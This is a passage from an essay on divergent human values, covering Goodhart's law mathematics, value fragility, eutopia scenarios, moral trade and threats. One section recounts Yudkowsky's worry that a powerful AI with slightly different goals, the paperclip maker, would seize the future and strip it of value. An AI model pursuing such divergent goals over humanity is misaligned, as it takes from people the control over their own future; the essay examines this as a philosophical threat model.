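Lewis imagined that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these traits are independent and normally distributed. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations (SD) above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 SD above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 SD above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will typically be about 3 SD above average, for a total of 6. So the richest person probably comes from the larger and slightly less intelligent group.

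*The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) applies the idea to happiness and then to morality. Everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But Scandinavians rate their lives most highly, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and people in African countries find their lives most meaningful. Two people who have always used the word "happy" in the same way may therefore disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. They learned the word from cases in which life satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning went together, and those cases didn't settle which matters most.

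Alexander thought that moral theories also agree about the familiar cases from which people learned them. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But with unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer might fill it with people singing hymns. Alexander realised that the statistical image understates this disagreement. The man with the strongest arm in the world still has a good grip, but a believer would find the universe of rats abominable, not second best. He preferred to compare moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

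Alexander's examples are doctrines taken to extremes, and perhaps few people would hold one after careful thought. He himself feels drawn to several of them at once but dislikes the extreme conclusions of them all. So part of the difference he describes is between conclusions the same person could reach, rather than between people.

### How much correlated values lose

Mathematics can show when values diverge a little and when a lot. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each score a million possible futures. Each set of scores is normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1. The two sets are jointly normal with correlation r = 0.9, so a plot of Ruth's scores against Daniel's forms an elliptical cloud.

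The best of a million futures by Ruth's own lights will score about 4.9 on average. If Daniel picks his favourite instead, her expected score is

r × 4.9 = 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4

With the average future as the reference world, Ruth's value share is about 0.9, the same as the correlation, whether Daniel chooses among a hundred futures or a trillion. Her absolute loss grows slowly, from about 0.25 SD with a hundred futures to 0.7 SD with a trillion, which is ten billion times as many options.

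Researchers study this problem under the name of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Here Daniel's score M acts as an imperfect measure of Ruth's score G:

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the difference between them. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe a measure in the jointly normal case as "inefficient, but it's not doomed". Selecting for it keeps producing more of the true goal, though less than selecting for the goal directly.

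Collapse requires a different kind of difference. Suppose Daniel's score equals Ruth's plus a bonus for something she doesn't care about. The bonus is zero except in one future out of 100,000, where it is between 50 and 150 points. The correlation between their scores is now about 0.95, higher than before. If they compared a thousand futures, there is a 99% chance they would agree about every one. But a million futures will include about ten with the bonus, and Daniel will nearly always choose the one where it is largest. Ruth can expect a score close to 0 from his choice, about what she would get from a future picked at random.

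This bonus is a crude version of a heavy-tailed difference, in which extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution allows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed several such cases. In one, G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the difference follows a power law. Stronger selection for M at first raises G and then lowers it, until G is no better than it would be without any selection. For differences of this kind, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than

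√(1/r² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, this means stopping at roughly the best half. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The measure and the goal differed only in the number that set how quickly the user's tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8, but the version with the best measured score achieved only 986 on the true goal, out of a possible 56,539. The simulation shows that a difference in one number can be enough to make the version that measures best do badly on the true goal, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as strong evidence about real systems.

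Heavy tails don't always cause collapse. If Ruth's own scores have a sufficiently heavier tail than the difference does, futures reach the top of Daniel's list mainly because of things she values too, and his choice is excellent for her. Thomas and Kwa proved that very strong selection leaves G at its average if the difference is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's.

Their proof assumes that the difference is independent of the goal, which one reviewer of the essay found implausible. Measures often fail because circumstances change. Smiling faces are a good sign of happiness today, but not in a world with more smiling dolls than people. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore drops the assumption. With normal distributions, G still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the difference does. But in a heavy-tailed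 example where large differences tend to go with low values of G, strong selection drives G down to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. G falls faster in that example if the tail is lighter. So the outcome depends both on how heavy the tail is and on whether Ruth dislikes the futures that Daniel likes for his own reasons.

Nobody has measured any of this for human values. Surveys cover ordinary options, and Ruth and Daniel could compare a thousand of those without encountering the bonus. Still, there is some reason to expect heavy tails, because a totalist's score for a future grows with the number of beings in it, and that number could vary by many powers of ten. If someone's values have an upper limit, their scores can't have a heavy upper tail.

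### Whether people are paperclippers to each other

Yudkowsky fears that a powerful AI whose goals differ slightly from ours would create a future with no value. The standard example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He argues that human value is fragile, because a future could lose almost all its worth by lacking one ingredient. One is boredom, which stops us from repeating a single perfect experience forever. Others are consciousness and contact with reality.

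In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the same argument applies between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent inside machines that simulate a good life. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, these friends are to Carlsmith roughly what the paperclip maker is to everyone. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, but with total power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering.

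Carlsmith thinks that many people would use total power far better than a paperclip maker would, and he doesn't conclude that people are paperclippers to each other. But he points out that the abstract argument for fragility sets no minimum size for a dangerous difference. A person's values may change a little after reading a book or falling in love, so by the same reasoning nobody could trust their own later self. This suggests that the argument needs evidence about which differences matter. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a related objection, that Yudkowsky's examples, such as a future without consciousness, are quite unusual ways of being slightly different.

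Carlsmith also thinks that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent controls everything. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power stop any of them from imposing their favourite world on the rest. One reader of the essay added that if strangers with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. He or she doubted that a person would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, despite having a larger share of power. That seems right about the present, but it is mostly another case of agreement about means. Strangers grow our food and discover our medicines whatever their ultimate goals, and they might be less useful to us if machines did both.

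### No easy eutopia

Even without a dictator, a future could lose most of its value. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and animals suffer very little.

Many people would call this close to perfect, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways in which it could fall far short:

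- It might occupy one solar system, when a galaxy could hold billions of times as much flourishing.
- It might treat conscious digital minds as property. Or it might give them the vote, and they might soon outnumber humans and abandon whatever is distinctive about human values.
- It might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban many recreational drugs.
- It might fill up with nearly identical happy lives, although variety matters.

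People disagree about which of these would be a serious loss, so no choice is safe in everyone's view. For example, environmentalists who want to leave other planets untouched would consider settling the galaxy a disaster.

To explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

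If a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future scores only about 0.03, while one in a thousand scores at least 0.48. Multiplication can also turn small differences between two people's values into a large loss. If Daniel's favourite world scores 0.9 on each of twenty factors by Ruth's values, her value share is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If she averages the factors instead, it is 0.9.

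Some values are products of several factors. For a totalist, a population's value is the number of beings times their average welfare, so a vast population with no welfare is worth nothing. But other goods seem to be added together rather than multiplied. Moore could think a world with pleasure but no knowledge was far worse than his ideal and still much better than an empty one. The product model therefore shows how value could be fragile, but it doesn't show that most people's values are fragile.

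Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views are "easygoing", meaning that a wide range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value, and which are "fussy". Views that are linear in resources, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value, are fussy about scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Linear views are probably fussy about quality too, because the best use of a planet may be far better than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite weak evidence that experiences differ this much: in a survey, more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

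A view with an upper limit on value seems easier to satisfy. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star already gets more than halfway to the limit. Whether the view is easygoing then depends on how it combines good and bad:

- It may apply equal limits to the good and the bad separately. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad then contains a star's worth of bad, which cancels more than half of the best possible good.
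- It may subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to the result. This makes the view easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly offset all the happiness elsewhere. Adding one happy solar system would then turn a universe no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. This is better evidence about theories than about people, because they consider only views that can compare every pair of prospects and follow the standard rules for valuing gambles, and many people's values may do neither. People can also hold views that philosophers find implausible. The typical participant in the study by Caviola and colleagues wanted a happy civilisation that would take up only a tiny part of one planet.

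### Three uses of the same resources

Invented numbers can show how far apart the theories of population and the disagreement about insects could push people who share the same facts. Suppose that the same resources could support any one of three worlds:

- **S (small):** 10¹⁰ people at a welfare of 100.
- **L (large):** 10¹² people at a welfare of 10.
- **M (minds like insects'):** 10¹⁹ insect-like minds at a welfare of 0.001.

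Total welfare is 10¹² in S, 10¹³ in L and 10¹⁶ in M. For each view, the table gives each world's value as a share of the value of the world that view ranks best, with the empty universe as the reference world. M contains no one whose welfare the human-only averagist counts, so its value on that view is zero by stipulation.

| View | S | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only totalism | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
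| Human-only averagism | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All-creature totalism | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The two human-only views use rival theories, yet each gets a tenth of its best value if the other determines the outcome. The two totalists share a theory and disagree only about whose welfare counts, but each gets much less if the other chooses. The human-only totalist gets nothing from M, and the all-creature totalist gets a thousandth of its best value from L. Different numbers would give different shares.

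Dividing the resources might seem a fair solution. Suppose the human-only totalist and averagist devote half to S and half to L. The totalist gets half of each total:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The averagist might hope for 0.55 too, but the combined population has an average welfare of

(5 × 10⁹ × 100 + 5 × 10¹¹ × 10) / (5 × 10⁹ + 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10.9

so the averagist's share is only about 0.11. An average can't be shared out by region. About 99% of the people live in the totalist's half, and they pull the average down wherever they are. Even if the totalist received only 1% of the resources, the average would fall from 100 to about 55.

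Tossing a coin for control of everything would work better. Each side would have an even chance of 1 or 0.1, which gives both an expected share of 0.55. The totalist would lose nothing in expectation, and the averagist would expect five times as much as they would get from the split. A world between S and L might be better still. If the same resources could support 10¹¹ people at a welfare of 60, both sides would get 0.6 for certain.

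Some opponents can do better than this. Suppose the human-only averagist and the all-creature totalist give a millionth of the resources to S and the rest to M. The resources for S support 10,000 people at a welfare of 100, so the average is still 100 and the averagist gets a share of 1. The all-creature totalist gets 0.999999. In the table these two are almost as far apart as possible, since each gets almost nothing if the other decides alone. A low value share there therefore doesn't rule out an excellent compromise.

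### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord discussed such deals in his 2015 article "Moral Trade". In a moral trade, at least one side agrees to an exchange because they think it makes the world better. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, both think the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind.

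Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives an example of such a compromise in space. Environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems could control the Earth, while utilitarians who want as much joy as possible could settle distant galaxies. Each side gives up something it hardly values. People can make similar deals if they care about different kinds of resources, or if one side is more patient or more willing to take risks.

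Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one person cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Each could then get almost as much of what they value as if they had controlled all the resources.

Trade is much less useful to people with linear values who want different things. If the human-only and all-creature totalists divide their resources between L and M, each gets a share of about 0.5, which is hardly more than the part they control. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who both care most about worship, but worship different gods, can't combine their aims in one ceremony. Either could more easily reach a deal with someone who cares about forests.

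A good outcome also depends on several conditions:

- The parties must be able to rely on each other's promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find deals that nobody would notice today.
- Power must be spread widely enough. If a few people control everything, most views will have nothing to offer in return. Insects and people who don't yet exist can't bargain at all, so they depend on someone who cares about them.
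- The majority must not ban what a minority values most. A hedonist might think that today's drug laws already do this.
- The timing must be right. People who still lack ordinary comforts might give up their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies too.

Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill has raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. This is a personal guess about how good the future will be according to the best moral view, not an estimate of how much any two people would value each other's worlds.

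### Threats

Knowing what other people value makes it possible to trade with them, but also to extort them. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could offer to treat animals well if Bob gives her something she wants, or she could threaten to mistreat many more animals than she otherwise would unless he gives it to her. The trade would leave both better off than if they had never met, while the threat would leave Bob worse off whether or not he gives in.

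Threats do the most damage when people carry them out. Suppose that a fraction f of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest goes to good things. If a unit of resources spent on a threat does k times as much harm as a unit well spent does good, the total value is

V = (1 − f) − kf

This reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + k). For someone who counts the harm and the good equally (k = 1), the future is no better than an empty universe once half of all resources go to threats. If k is 3, a quarter is enough, and if k is 100, about 1%. Views that weigh suffering heavily are therefore the most exposed to threats. Someone who cares about insects is exposed too, because an opponent who doesn't care about them could make enormous numbers of insect-like minds suffer with few resources.

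Bob could lose a lot even if Alice never carries out a threat, because he may use most of his resources to meet her demands. People with strong moral scruples may also be less willing to make threats themselves. Laws against threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept such laws or that the laws would last. Little has been published on threats, partly because researchers fear that explaining how they work will encourage people to make them.

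### Values that saturate

Much of the conflict so far comes from values that keep growing with resources. In the model at the start, suppose instead that Ruth's and Daniel's personal projects stop adding value after 50 points each. If Daniel is in charge, Ruth's share never falls below 100/150, or 0.67, however large R becomes. If they divide at least 200 units of resources, they can each have all 150 points they want.

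Many people may be like this. Suppose one group would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second would still have all but one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

But as people become very rich, they may spend more on whatever desires they still haven't satisfied, which needn't be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who collect galaxies like stamps, want ever more shrines to themselves, or compete to own the largest work of art. Billionaires today give away only about 6% of what a 5% return on their wealth would bring them. This suggests that extreme wealth doesn't automatically make people generous. It doesn't show that their selfish desires never run out, since they may keep money for power or security, or not get round to giving it away.

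Someone who wants only a limited amount of good may still object to any amount of bad. Ruth might be content with one happy planet but still care about suffering in every other galaxy, so she would not be satisfied with a deal that gave her the planet and let others do as they liked elsewhere.

### Wishes about one's own life

Many of people's strongest wishes are about their own lives and families rather than how the universe is arranged. Suppose Bob and Sally each want only a good life for themselves. Carlsmith counts complete egoists as a clear case of conflicting values, and if Bob controlled everything, Sally might get nothing. But if they divided a rich world between them, both could have almost everything they want, because neither minds what happens in the other's half.

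Such wishes therefore make total control by one person more dangerous and sharing easier. They can also help someone who does care about the wider world. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and would give up little by treating such minds well, a minority that cares could pay the majority to do so.

This works less well for wishes about rank, since Bob and Sally can't each own more than the other. Self-interested wants also have no natural limit. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of themselves as possible. Self-interested people may also create miserable servants for their own convenience, which would matter to Ruth even if her own life were perfect.

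### How far human similarity helps

People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, and an AI may share none of these. Carlsmith accepts that this makes people more alike, but says nobody has shown that it is enough to overcome the argument for fragility. Moorhouse and MacAskill expressed the same doubt with their needle-in-a-haystack image.

But a near match may be good enough. In the jointly normal example, Ruth and Daniel rarely gave a future exactly the same score, but she still got 90% of what she could have had. If Daniel fills a planet with music and Ruth would have filled it with gardens, she may find his planet nearly as good as hers, because she has much the same capacity for enjoyment as he does and can understand why people love it.

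Similar feelings help less when people disagree about how many beings should exist, or which ones. In M there would be nobody to have those feelings. Even if the people in S and L had the same emotions and enjoyed the same music, the totalist and the averagist would each lose nine tenths of the possible value if the other decided.
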